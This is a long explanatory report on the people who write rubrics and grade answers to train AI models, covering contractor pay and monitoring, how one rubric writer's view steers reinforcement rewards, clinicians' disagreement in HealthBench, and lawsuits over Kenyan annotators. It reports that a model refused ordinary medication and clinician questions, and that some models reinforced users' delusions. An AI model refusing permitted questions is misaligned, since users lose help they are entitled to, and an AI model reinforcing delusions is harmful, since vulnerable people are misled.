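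A worker's income depends on the advertised hourly rate and on how many hours the firm agrees to count. Human Resources Director's *When the people training AI are training themselves out of a job* (2026), citing The New York Times, reports that Mercor pays more than 30,000 contractors over $4 million a day. If it pays that much seven days a week, and roughly that many people work in a given week, the average is about $930 a week. Someone on the median advertised rate of $50 an hour would earn that in less than 19 hours.

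Incomes vary widely around the average. Dzieza interviewed a playwright who was making $10,000 a month. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) mentions a radiologist who earned about as much in an hour as another contractor did in a week. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* drew on more than 50 interviews with contractors for Scale AI's platform Outlier and its competitors, and found that Outlier mostly didn't pay contractors for time spent in training and meetings.

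Rates can also fall while the work stays the same. Lindsay was one of about 5,000 people whom Mercor paid $21 an hour to tag the contents of Instagram videos for Meta. In early November 2025 Mercor ended the project, then invited the workers to a new one called Nova, which was the same job at $16 an hour. That was below the minimum wage in California and some other states. A supervisor wrote that Mercor would not actively hire in such states, but that people already on the project could continue at the lower rate.

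### How one lawyer's view becomes thousands of grades

Surge's annotators used to spend much of their time comparing answers and explaining their choices. According to Contrary Research, the company's experts also began to write rubrics. One person now writes each rubric and another reviews it. Others write the ideal answer, or write out each step toward it as if a chatbot were thinking to itself. In some projects, teams of bankers or consultants invent a company, with a hundred or more emails, forecasts and slide decks, so that a second team can test a model inside it.

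A made-up example shows how a writer's opinion gets into the training. Suppose a lawyer writes a request from a tenant whose landlord won't fix the heating. The lawyer then lists three criteria and gives them points. During training, the model produces several answers, and an AI judge checks each one against the list:

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that the rules differ by state | 4 | 4 | 4 |
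| Tells the tenant to notify the landlord in writing | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Suggests negotiating before filing an official complaint | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 7 |

The first two criteria test legal knowledge, but the third is a view about how tenants should deal with landlords. Answer B gives the same legal information but advises the tenant to call the housing inspector at once, and many tenants' lawyers would agree with that advice. If one of those lawyers had written the rubric and given the three points for advising the tenant to call the inspector, B would have scored 10 and A 7.

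The software turns these totals into rewards of 1.0 and 0.7. In a common training method, group relative policy optimization, it then compares each reward with the average for the same request:

advantage = reward − average reward

If the model produces four answers like A and four like B, the average is 0.85. The advantage is +0.15 for A and −0.15 for B, so training makes answers like A more likely. All eight answers got the law right, so the seven points for legal knowledge cancel out. The lawyer's opinion about negotiating therefore determines everything the model learns from this request. This will happen more often in fields the model already knows well.

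Giving the opinion fewer points may not help. Many versions of the method also divide the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is 0.15 here, so A gets +1 and B gets −1. If negotiating had been worth one point instead of three, A and B would still have gotten +1 and −1.

If the request comes up ten times in training and the model gives eight answers each time, the judge applies the lawyer's criteria to 80 answers. One linguist told Dzieza that he used to complete three or four rubrics a week. At three a week for 50 weeks, he would have written 150 rubrics, enough to grade 12,000 answers at 80 answers per rubric. The model may also apply what it learned to requests that no rubric covers, such as a dispute with an employer.

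Several things can reduce one writer's influence. A reviewer may remove a criterion that looks like a personal opinion, and other lawyers on the project may favor the opposite advice. The AI company may also use a rubric only for testing. But if all the writers follow the same instruction to favor compromise, adding more lawyers will not balance the result.

### Skills and values

Some of these jobs require almost no value judgments. Ernest, a former online tutor, listened to recordings slowed to a tenth of their normal speed and marked, to the millisecond, when each person started and stopped speaking. Another annotator could check his marks against the same recording.

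Other jobs have nothing comparable to check answers against. A Texan with a master's degree in divinity used Surge's work platform to teach voice models how much feeling to put into an answer. A user whose dog had died, for example, needed a different tone from one planning a trip. Katya judged whether a chatbot's tone suited language learners in Southeast Asia. Dzieza also found an advertisement for experts in "North American early to mid-teen humor" who could explain jokes in clear, logical language.

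Safety work involves values more directly, because someone has to decide what a model should refuse. *Bilingual German Generalist Expert*, on AITraining.jobs, is a Mercor listing seeking people to write and classify German prompts that test how models handle sensitive topics. It offered $48 to $52 an hour, slightly less than Mercor's MacBook job. The median pay for safety-testing jobs open to US residents is $90 an hour across all firms, ranging from $50 at Mercor to $150 at AfterQuery.

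Many professional tasks require both expert knowledge and value judgments. A civil rights attorney is well qualified to identify mistakes about discrimination law, but might also have to decide whether a chatbot should encourage an employee to sue, or how it should present the arguments over affirmative action. The advertised rate of $400 doesn't show which kind of question the client wants answered. Doctors who write rubrics for health advice also need both when they decide how cautious a chatbot should be.

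Paying for "stumpers", requests that make a model fail, causes a problem when the requests concern values. A model that recommends changing between two train lines that don't connect has plainly failed, but on a question of values, a model fails when its answer departs from what the rubric's writer wanted. A worker who cannot find a real weakness has some incentive to write a narrower or more idiosyncratic rubric and count the mismatch as a failure. Whether reviewers catch this depends on how well they know the field and how much time they have.

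Stumpers also become harder to find as models improve. By late 2025 the linguist was lucky to complete one rubric a week, because the model could find the right papers on any obscure theory or Indigenous language he asked about. When the project ended, he could find openings only for medical experts, human resources managers and teachers. He had been out of work for five months when he spoke to Dzieza. Carolina Perez Sands, a speech pathologist who trained models in Portuguese for Mercor, said the model learned her corrections within about a week. The professions with the most influence at any time are therefore those in which models still make mistakes that clients will pay to fix.

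### Working against the clock

Mercor tracks working time with a program called Insightful. Chris, who used to draft episodes of a reality television show, told Dzieza that it recorded his time to the second and, if he stopped typing for a few minutes, showed a prompt asking whether he was working. Mercor could deduct time that the program classed as unproductive. Chris saw colleagues mention in the chat that a difficult task had taken them too long, and the next day they were gone. He began switching the program off while he read instructions and whenever he went over the target time, so he worked part of the day unpaid.

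An hourly wage with a strict time limit works much like pay per task. On another project, a retail specialist's target fell from eight hours per task to five and then to three and a half. At $50 an hour, the payment for one task would have dropped from $400 to $175. If the work still took her eight hours and she hid the extra time, she would earn $21.88 an hour.

This arrangement favors criteria that are quick to write and easy for a reviewer to approve. A criterion like "Mentions that the rules differ by state" takes a minute to write, while working out when a frightened tenant should be told to fight takes much longer, and a reviewer may disagree with the result. Nearly everyone Dzieza interviewed said that demands rose while time limits and pay fell as a project went on, so workers may put less thought into a rubric in the project's last week than in its first.

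Workers know little about how firms judge them. People who lose their jobs on Surge's platform often get no notice and just log in to find no tasks, which they call "the dash of death". The Texan found that the support button had stopped working too, and never learned whether he was dropped for working too much or too badly. Vendors can replace people easily because independent contractors cost them almost nothing between tasks. Lawsuits against Mercor, Surge and Scale AI dispute the workers' status as contractors.

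The firms also require secrecy. One Mercor agreement allows workers to describe their job only in general terms, such as providing expertise in a field "to improve models for a top AI lab". Some workers are so afraid of breaking the rules that they invent new names for projects that already have code names, calling Raven "Poe", for example. Matthew McMullen, an executive who has worked in the industry for about a decade, told Dzieza that the secrecy keeps pay down because workers can't use experience they can't prove to bargain for more.

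Secrecy can affect the rubrics as well. A lawyer who doesn't know whether a chatbot will serve law firms or the general public has to guess how much warning its answers need. Secrecy also limits what outsiders know, and the public knows Mercor has worked for Anthropic largely because journalists reported it.

### Annotators who use AI

Vendors forbid workers to use AI because clients are paying for human expertise, and they give this as one reason for the monitoring. When the retail specialist's target fell to three and a half hours, she switched off Insightful and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to write a question they couldn't answer. She then asked another chatbot to check whether the result sounded like AI and, if it did, to make it sound more human.

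Employees of data firms told Dzieza that keeping out AI-written work is a constant battle, but there seem to be no published estimates of how often these professionals submit it. Workers who do so have good reason to hide it, and the vendors have little reason to publish a number that would alarm their clients.

Screening can also hurt honest workers. If AI wrote 100 of 1,000 submissions, and a detector flagged 90 percent of those and 5 percent of the rest, it would flag 90 AI submissions and 45 human ones. One in three flagged submissions would then be honest work, and a firm that removes people without explanation would never hear from the workers it wrongly removed.

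Besides paying for work that nobody did, the client may get less varied work. If 30 lawyers each ask the same chatbot for a first draft of a rubric, their criteria will probably be more alike than if they had worked alone. The client may believe it has bought 30 professional opinions, even though many of them started from the same model's drafts.

### How much workers decide for themselves

Chris said that when people at Mercor asked for guidance, a manager might reply with a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes and the words "Use your judgment". Workers who judged wrongly could lose their jobs. Several complained that inexperienced managers gave contradictory instructions in fields they barely understood.

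Surge gave some of its workers much more detailed rules. In July 2025, Inc. magazine reported on a Surge document titled "Updated Safety Guidance", which Surge took offline after the magazine asked about it. According to Futurism, the document covered topics including medical advice, sexually explicit content, hate speech and violence, and Surge's contractors help train models such as Claude. The document told data workers that chatbots could now say more than before, and used examples to show where a chatbot should refuse.

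Rules like these limit workers' discretion, but workers still have to decide whether a particular joke counts as hate speech, or whether a question about drug doses comes from a nurse or from a person in danger. Futurism concludes that contractors become responsible for difficult decisions with a major effect on the chatbots. That may overstate any one contractor's role, since reviewers and the AI company can overrule contractors. It is also unclear whether Surge set these rules itself or passed on a client's.

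Surge told Inc. that the document was several years old and "purely for our internal research", and that its examples were deliberately provocative to teach models what danger looks like. According to Futurism, Surge had last updated it in July 2024, a year before the report. Surge's reply could still be accurate, since an old document can be updated and contractors may work on internal research. But Surge did not publish the rules its contractors were using instead.

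## Clinicians who judge ChatGPT's answers on health and suicide

Some of the best-documented specialists in this work are the doctors and psychologists who judge how ChatGPT answers people who are ill, deluded or suicidal. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15 percent of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT now has more than a billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), so if the rate has held, at least 1.5 million people have such conversations each week. OpenAI credits about 170 clinicians with helping to improve the answers these users get.

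### From a physician's criterion to a score

OpenAI released HealthBench, a test of how AI models handle health conversations, in May 2025. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who between them had practiced in 60 countries and covered 26 specialties and 49 languages. One physician may have practiced in several countries, and the country count doesn't show how many of the 262 came from any one place.

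The test contains 5,000 synthetic conversations, and physicians wrote a rubric for each. Every criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for things a good answer should leave out. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which used these rubrics to grade the AI summaries in Google's search results, counted a median of 12 criteria per question. About 30 percent of the criteria described content to avoid.

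An AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, takes one criterion at a time and decides whether the answer meets it. Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *HealthBench-Psych*, give the formula for a conversation:

score = points for the criteria met / total of all positive points

In an invented example, a user has had suicidal thoughts since a divorce, wants to talk about it, and asks not to be given a hotline number. Answer A talks with the user and respects the request. Answer B also talks with the user but adds a hotline number. Answer C gives the number and ends the conversation.

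| Invented criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the user is in immediate danger | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Responds to what the user said about the divorce | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Gives a crisis line | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Refuses to continue the conversation | −8 | 0 | 0 | −8 |
| Score | | 13/20 = 0.65 | 20/20 = 1.00 | −1/20 = −0.05 |

The crisis-line criterion accounts for the whole difference between A and B. Another physician might fear that ignoring the request would drive the user away, and so assign −7 points to giving the number. The positive points would then total 13, so A would score 13/13, or 1.00, and B would score 6/13, or 0.46. The two physicians could agree on all the research about crisis lines and still give this criterion opposite signs.

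HealthBench is a test, so its criteria change a model only if developers train on them or use the scores to decide what to fix or release. Physicians working with OpenAI wrote the criteria, but Flathers and colleagues note that its competitors Anthropic and Meta also report HealthBench results.

The standard includes few conversations about suicide. Flathers and colleagues had three clinicians pick out the 610 conversations relevant to mental health, and only 19 of these were mainly about suicide or self-harm. If a model's score on those 19 fell from perfect to zero, its overall score would drop by less than 0.4 percentage points.

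The rubrics also penalize refusals. Claude Opus 5 refused to answer in 10 of the 610 conversations, mostly questions about psychiatric medication or questions from clinicians about their patients, and scored near or below zero on them. Flathers and colleagues take no position on whether it should have refused.

### How often the physicians agree

OpenAI also had physicians check whether answers met certain criteria, so that it could compare their judgments with the AI judge's. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 of these judgments, made by 186 of the physicians. The judgments covered 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. Physicians may disagree even more about criteria written for a single conversation, which were not included.

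The physicians disagreed on 22.5 percent of cases. They marked criteria as met 77 percent of the time, so chance alone would produce agreement on about 65 percent of cases. Ninety-four percent of cases had two graders, and treating all cases that way gives a kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, of roughly 0.36. Low agreement is common in medicine. In field trials of the American psychiatric manual DSM-5, the kappa for diagnosing major depression was 0.28.

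The AI judge, GPT-4.1, agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with one another. *Does the Citation Matter?* repeated OpenAI's comparison on 3,000 judgments using macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives "met" and "not met" equal weight even though "not met" is rarer. GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against the physicians, who scored 0.681 against each other. It is a fair substitute for one more physician, but when physicians disagree, it can agree with only some of them.

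Flathers and colleagues had GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash grade the same answers from 20 models. All three ranked the models in nearly the same order, but Gemini's scores averaged 0.12 higher than Claude's. The top five models' scores were within 0.02 of one another.

A few unusually strict physicians would be an easy explanation for the disagreement, but the data don't support it. Knowing which physician made a judgment explained just 2.4 percent of the variation, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the rate of split cases by 0.06 percentage points. Nor did any two medical specialties differ reliably. The clearest pattern involved the kind of uncertainty in the conversation, which physicians had classified separately:

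| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases on which physicians split |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Medical knowledge is unsettled | 13.4% |
| Information is missing or the question is ambiguous | 28.0% |

Physicians apparently have little trouble agreeing on how to answer when the science is unclear, perhaps because they can all accept an answer that admits the uncertainty. They disagree more often when a user leaves something out and the model must ask, guess or send the person to an emergency room. Criteria about seeking context divided them most often (30.0 percent), followed by emergency referrals (25.8 percent).

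Even this pattern explains only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement. Some of the rest may come from individual physicians being inconsistent, which can't be measured because no physician graded the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest writing test cases with less missing information. That would help the benchmark, but real users will still omit information.

### The clinicians behind the October 2025 update

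OpenAI drew on its Global Physician Network, a group of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists, for its work on users in distress. In September 2025 it cited the help of more than 90 physicians from 30 countries, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI's mental health roadmap*. By late October it counted more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners.

Each clinician wrote ideal answers, analyzed the model's answers, rated answers for safety, gave general advice, or did some combination of these. OpenAI doesn't break down the total number of clinicians by task, so a psychiatrist who wrote hundreds of answers would count the same as one who commented on the overall approach. OpenAI's account also omits how the company chose the clinicians and what it paid them.

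The clinicians worked within a framework that OpenAI built. The company wrote guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing ideal and undesired behavior in three areas: psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on AI. Outside experts reviewed its definitions and policies. OpenAI then trained the model and measured the results against the guides.

Psychiatrists and psychologists compared more than 1,800 answers from the new GPT-5 model and older models. OpenAI also ran automated tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area:

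| | Drop in undesired answers since GPT-4o, rated by clinicians | August GPT-5, automated compliance | October GPT-5, automated compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 39% | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% | 50% | 97% |

On psychosis and mania, the automated failure rate fell from 73 to 8 percent, a drop of 89 percent, while the clinicians saw a drop of 39 percent. The figures are not directly comparable, because the clinicians used GPT-4o as the baseline and the automated tests used an earlier GPT-5. But the automated tests measure compliance with OpenAI's own guides, and a model trained to follow those guides should do especially well on such tests. The clinicians' smaller numbers are probably better evidence of how much the answers improved in the judgment of people who treat patients.

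OpenAI also estimated that noncompliant answers in real use fell by 65 percent in the first two areas and about 80 percent in the third. Its sample conversations show the behavior it wanted. In one, a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. ChatGPT sympathizes with the fear, says plainly that no aircraft can do this, offers a calming exercise and suggests talking to a professional or someone they trust. In another, a user prefers talking to AI over "real people", and ChatGPT replies that it is there to add to the good things people give, not to replace them.

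### One default for divided experts

When clinicians rated answers as desirable or undesirable, they agreed between 71 and 77 percent of the time. OpenAI calls this "fair" reliability, but whether it is depends on the share of answers they rated desirable, which OpenAI did not publish. Kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, would be between 0.42 and 0.54 if that share were half, and between 0.09 and 0.28 if it were 80 percent.

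The average also doesn't show how the disagreements were distributed. An agreement rate of about 75 percent could mean that clinicians divided 85 to 15 on every answer, or that they were unanimous on half of the answers and evenly divided on the rest. In the first case, OpenAI could follow the majority and satisfy most clinicians every time. In the second, no choice would satisfy more than half of them on the evenly divided answers. HealthBench can't show which case is closer to the truth, because with two graders every disagreement is a tie. Asking ten or twenty clinicians about each disputed answer would show how closely they are divided.

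Disagreement among clinicians does less damage in ordinary practice, because two therapists can handle the same situation differently and a patient who dislikes one approach can look for the other. ChatGPT's default applies to everyone who writes something similar, so even a view held by 40 percent of clinicians may never appear in its answers.

OpenAI could instead take the most cautious clinician's view, but then a small minority could cause ChatGPT to redirect people whom most clinicians would have kept talking to. Asking the user a question first makes sense when clinicians disagree because they lack information. But someone in crisis may not answer, and physicians disagree most often about the criteria on seeking context.

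### What clinical training can settle

Clinicians are the right people to ask whether two drugs are dangerous together, or whether a run of excited messages looks like mania. They can also estimate how often a particular reply calms people down. Medical training helps less with choices that depend on how much weight to give a user's wishes.

False alarms are one example. OpenAI acknowledges that it must tolerate some mistaken flags to catch a useful share of rare dangerous conversations. If 150 of 100,000 users show explicit signs of suicidal intent, a detector that catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else will flag 135 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake. Clinicians can help estimate the harm of a missed crisis and of an unwanted intervention. But whether 1,000 people should be interrupted so that 135 others get help is a moral question, and the answer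 depends on the interruption. Showing a phone number is a minor disruption, while breaking off the conversation could do a lonely person considerable harm.

Emotional reliance is even harder to judge. OpenAI's guide focuses on exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. A psychologist can recognize isolation that is making someone ill. But some people are content with few friends, and whether a chatbot should encourage them to socialize more depends on a view of how people ought to live. OpenAI had already instructed its models in the Model Spec to support users' real-world relationships, so clinicians who rate answers against that goal are partly applying the company's values.

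HealthBench also mixes the two kinds of question. Borgohain and Mariathas had three AI models classify its shared criteria as factual, procedural or normative, and by majority vote the models classified about 70 percent as normative. The models agreed only moderately, and a criterion may count as normative merely because it calls for an "appropriate" answer. Still, few of these criteria resemble medical exam questions.

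### Patients and the choice of experts

In its account of the October update, OpenAI credits clinicians and doesn't mention patients or other people with lived experience of mental illness. In a statement on lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health, OpenAI says it also engages advocacy groups. In its announcement of MentalHealthBench, its newer test, OpenAI includes a section on users' perspectives but credits licensed experts with helping to develop the test.

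*K-Bench* (2026), another test of mental health conversations, included patients on its ten-person panel, alongside clinicians, researchers and two AI developers. These patients had seen human therapists and had also used AI for support. The panel first decided that the test should measure whether a model can keep up a safe and competent conversation, not just whether it can spot emergencies. Clinicians then developed the rubric and supplied the ratings, so patients had more influence on what the test measured than on how models were rated.

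The absence of patients could matter most in deciding when to override someone's wishes. A person who was hospitalized against their will after asking for help may want a chatbot to respond differently than a psychiatrist who has lost a patient would. In *When psychiatry does not learn*, Jackman (2026) argues that professional authority in psychiatry can determine whose testimony people believe and which harms they measure. The essay is about psychiatric care, not chatbots, but a benchmark written by clinicians could have the same blind spot. Adding patients would not produce a single patient view, because patients also disagree with one another.

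OpenAI also has an eight-member Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, announced on October 14, 2025. Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI forms AI, well-being council* lists psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction among the members' fields. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes their role as advising, asking questions and helping to define healthy interactions with AI. Some members had already advised the company informally, for example on parental controls.

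*OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included* criticized the council's makeup in its headline and reported that the council had met once and that OpenAI seemed more interested at first in how ChatGPT could benefit people's mental health than in new safeguards. The lack of a suicide prevention expert is less serious if the council is only one source of advice, and 13 days later OpenAI described how psychiatrists and psychologists from its larger network had reviewed answers about suicide. But OpenAI selected both groups, and one council member, the public health expert Robert K. Ross, had previously advised a commission on the company's nonprofit.

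Outsiders soon found failures that were clear without any debate about values. Briefly's *Has OpenAI really made ChatGPT better for users with mental health problems?*, which relays a Guardian story, reports that the updated model gave some alarming responses to prompts that combined suicidal thoughts with requests for practical information. Experts told the Guardian that OpenAI needed to do more.

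### New tests and remaining gray areas in 2026

OpenAI has since extended the work with an update that it says helps ChatGPT notice danger building up over time, so that it can calm the conversation, withhold harmful details or redirect the user. In a separate partnership, the company is working with the American Psychological Association on how its products affect young people.

In September 2026, OpenAI released MentalHealthBench, which it developed with more than 80 licensed experts. It covers everyday stress and difficult relationships as well as emergencies, and OpenAI says such conversations require respect for people's agency, among other things. DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), a machine-written news item, reports that the test has 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages and 5,262 weighted criteria. That would be about twice as many mental health conversations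 as in HealthBench, but only about four criteria for each, so a single criterion could often change a score more than one in HealthBench would.

The most extensive independent evidence comes from Transluce, a nonprofit that studies the behavior of AI models. In August 2026 it published results from more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 versions of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. More than 30 clinical experts, from organizations including Crisis Text Line, helped define and validate the 14 behaviors it measured. AI judges scored the conversations. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymized information about real conversations, and Transluce published a template of its agreements with the companies so that readers could assess its independence.

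Recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide in these tests. The newest ones reinforced delusions or mania in about 2 to 36 percent of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69 to 82 percent for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. These results support OpenAI's claim of progress, but they don't show how much of it came from the clinicians, since other companies' models improved too. Progress also may not be steady. Flathers and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly lower than GPT-5.5 on the mental health part of HealthBench, and the newest Claude and Kimi models also scored lower than their predecessors.

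CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* reports on a lawsuit claiming that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health struggles. A court might hold OpenAI liable for answering such a question, even though HealthBench's rubrics give a model almost no credit for refusing it.

Transluce found that many of the remaining problems arose when models treated a user's situation as a practical task. Recent models would still help with creative writing about suicide even when details suggested that users were writing about themselves. Such a user might be a novelist, someone using fiction to cope with a bad night, or someone in immediate danger. Clinicians can identify the warning signs, but OpenAI still has to decide how often it is willing to interrupt novelists in order to reach users in danger.

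## Laws and court cases on annotation work

Before ChatGPT launched, workers in Nairobi labeled descriptions of suicide for OpenAI for less than $2 an hour. Their employer was Sama, an outsourcing company based in San Francisco. Sama and its former client Meta are now defendants in cases that could decide whether a technology company must answer in Kenya for the treatment of people it hired through a contractor. Governments elsewhere have begun to write rules that cover annotators, usually as part of broader laws on gig work or AI.

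### Sama's work for OpenAI

According to Perrigo's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (2023), a TIME investigation, from November 2021 OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of passages describing acts such as child abuse, murder, torture and self-harm. About three dozen workers, split into three teams for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence, labeled these passages rather than comparing chatbot answers. OpenAI used the labels to train a detector, which it built into ChatGPT to block toxic text before users saw it.

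Perrigo reviewed payslips and internal documents and interviewed four of the workers. Sama disputed much of what they said:

| | Workers and documents | Sama |
|---|---|---|
| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Counseling | Rare; two workers were offered only group sessions | Individual and group sessions, available at any time |

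At 250 passages a shift, a worker had an average of about two minutes for each. At Sama's figure, the average would be nearly eight minutes. Some passages had well over 1,000 words, which take about four minutes just to read. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work, and Sama said this also had to cover benefits, infrastructure and supervisors. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was then $1.52 an hour.

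All four workers described lasting mental harm. One had recurring visions after reading an account of sexual abuse and said of the job, "That was torture". Four anonymous interviews can't show how common such harm was among the three dozen. The evidence on pay is stronger because it includes payslips.

Some of the work also required judgment that nobody had prepared the workers for. One worker asked OpenAI's researchers whether to label a story as sexual violence if it began with a rape but the victim later seemed to consent. The document where she asked contains no reply, and OpenAI declined to comment.

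Sama canceled the work in February 2022, eight months early. It said OpenAI had asked it to collect images in illegal categories. OpenAI called this a miscommunication and said it had never wanted images of child sexual abuse. Workers said managers had told them the reason was a TIME article published that month about Sama's treatment of Facebook moderators. Most of the team moved to other projects and lost a monthly bonus of about $70 for handling explicit material, and some lost their jobs. One worker said the work had been "a way to provide for our families."

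OpenAI told Perrigo that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. Meta has since made a similar argument in court.

### Whether Meta can be sued in Kenya

Meta hired Sama in 2019 to remove violent and hateful posts from Facebook in sub-Saharan Africa. Daniel Motaung, a South African who moderated posts in Nairobi, sued both companies in May 2022. After Meta moved the work to another contractor, Majorel, more than 180 other moderators sued in 2023 over losing their jobs. They say Meta told Majorel not to hire anyone who had worked for Sama.

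The moderators judged posts by Facebook users rather than answers from a chatbot, but their cases matter to annotators because annotators are employed through the same kind of arrangement. Sama signed the contracts and paid the wages, while Meta supplied the material and the software.

Motaung accuses the companies of forced labor and human trafficking. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, the suit alleges that misleading job advertisements gave no warning of what the work involved, and that Sama brought people from other countries under false pretenses. News Central's *Former Facebook Moderators in Kenya Sue Over Mental Health* reports that migrant workers in the second case say they entered on business visas instead of work permits. According to The Citizen's *PTSD, depression and anxiety*, the petitioners' symptoms include insomnia, hallucinations, panic attacks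 and flashbacks. The petitioners also say they knew the work protected people at home, for instance by keeping families from seeing the bodies of their relatives online.

Sama calls Motaung's allegations "both inaccurate and disappointing". It denies that conditions were poor and says its employees received a living wage, full benefits and professional counseling (GhanaWeb, 2026). Conditions may have changed since then. Fairwork (2025), an Oxford research project that scores employers, lists changes Sama made in connection with the project's assessment.

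Meta's main defense is that the case doesn't belong in Kenya. Kenya Law's *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (2024), the judgment on Meta's appeal, records its lawyers' argument that the Kenyan constitution didn't bind the two Meta companies because they were registered in Delaware and Ireland, did no business in Kenya and had no real or virtual presence there. The lawyers also said the companies hadn't employed the moderators, since Sama had signed the contracts and accepted full responsibility as the employer.

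The moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, replied that Facebook has millions of Kenyan users and that Meta pays Kenya's tax on digital services. Mutemi also cited an earlier Kenyan decision to argue that a company can be liable for harm to outsourced workers if it assigns and supervises their work.

Meta had asked the labor court to remove it from both cases before any trial. Under Kenyan law a defendant can do this with a preliminary objection, which raises a pure point of law and assumes that the other side's facts are true. But Meta's objection depended on disputed facts, such as whether it did business in Kenya and employed the moderators. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal ruled that only a full hearing could settle those questions, and dismissed Meta's appeals in both cases.

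Meta has lost its attempts to get out of the cases, but no final judgment has found that it employed the moderators. The moderators' supporters have sometimes overstated their victories. In *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*, an overview of the litigation, Nothias writes that Motaung's lawyers successfully argued in February 2023 that Meta was a party to the employment contract. But the passage of that ruling quoted in the appeal judgment only gave Motaung a chance to deliver the court papers to Meta abroad in the proper way. In the second case, a judge went further and called Meta the "true employer", partly because the moderators worked in Facebook's software. That ruling came before a trial, and the Court of Appeal later left the same question open.

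Interim orders in the moderators' favor have also been hard to enforce. In June 2023 the labor court ordered psychiatric and medical care for the moderators. The two sides entered mediation under a former chief justice that August, but it failed. Mutemi accused the companies of "buying time". In December the court refused to hold Meta in contempt.

The labor court has since combined the two cases. Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the court ordered a Meta director to be cross-examined about a sworn statement that Meta had no part in hiring or dismissing moderators. Witnesses for Sama must also testify. The parties were then waiting for a hearing date, almost four years after Motaung sued. The April order is the latest widely reported step in the case. In November, Ngugi's *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content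 Moderators* (2026) still described the litigation as a test of whether Meta can disclaim responsibility for people it never formally employed.

Reports differ on how much money the moderators want. A press report carried by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre puts the sum at $1.6 billion, while Mwananchi's *Kenyan judge declines to suspend case against Facebook* gives 25.9 billion shillings, or roughly $200 million. The larger figure may come from a third Kenyan case, in which Ethiopian petitioners want Meta to create a 1.6 billion fund for victims of online hatred.

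That third case concerns Facebook posts during the war in Tigray. One petitioner's father, a chemistry professor, was shot dead after posts identified him as Tigrayan. According to *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026), Kenya's High Court agreed to hear the case because Facebook had a content review center in Nairobi when the petitioners filed. Meta had outsourced that center to Sama. The moderators' presence in Nairobi therefore helped give a Kenyan court jurisdiction over Meta in a case about harm to people in Ethiopia.

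### Unions, layoffs and a bill in Kenya's parliament

In May 2023, more than 150 people who had worked on content for Meta, ByteDance and OpenAI formed what the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre calls Africa's first content moderators' union, with support from the Communications Workers' Union of Kenya. A union could bargain for things workers can't easily win through the lawsuits, such as a limit on passages per shift, but it needs an employer to bargain with. In June 2026 a Kenyan court ruled that outsourced workers may join unions and benefit from collective agreements at the workplace, and the national union federation welcomed the decision (Omelo and Nyarianya, in *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers*).

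By then many of the jobs had gone. In April 2026 Sama announced that it would dismiss 1,108 people in Nairobi because Meta had ended a contract. HapaKenya (2026) reports that most of these workers trained AI. Sama said it had tried to keep the work, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026).

Some workers had earlier complained about having to label intimate footage from Meta's camera glasses. A Kenyan workers' organization alleged that Meta ended its contract with Sama because they spoke out. Meta blamed Sama's performance but had not directly addressed the allegation, according to WeeTracker's *Kenyan Data Workers Who Flagged Meta Smart Glasses Sex Videos Fired*. The workers' accounts also prompted privacy investigations in Kenya and Britain, which could protect the people in the videos without helping the workers who had to watch them.

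In August, 30 former workers filed a new suit for 3.6 billion shillings, or 120 million each. Muthoni (2026) reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* that the suit covers training AI on footage from the glasses as well as moderation. It could test a company's duties to annotators more directly than the two older cases.

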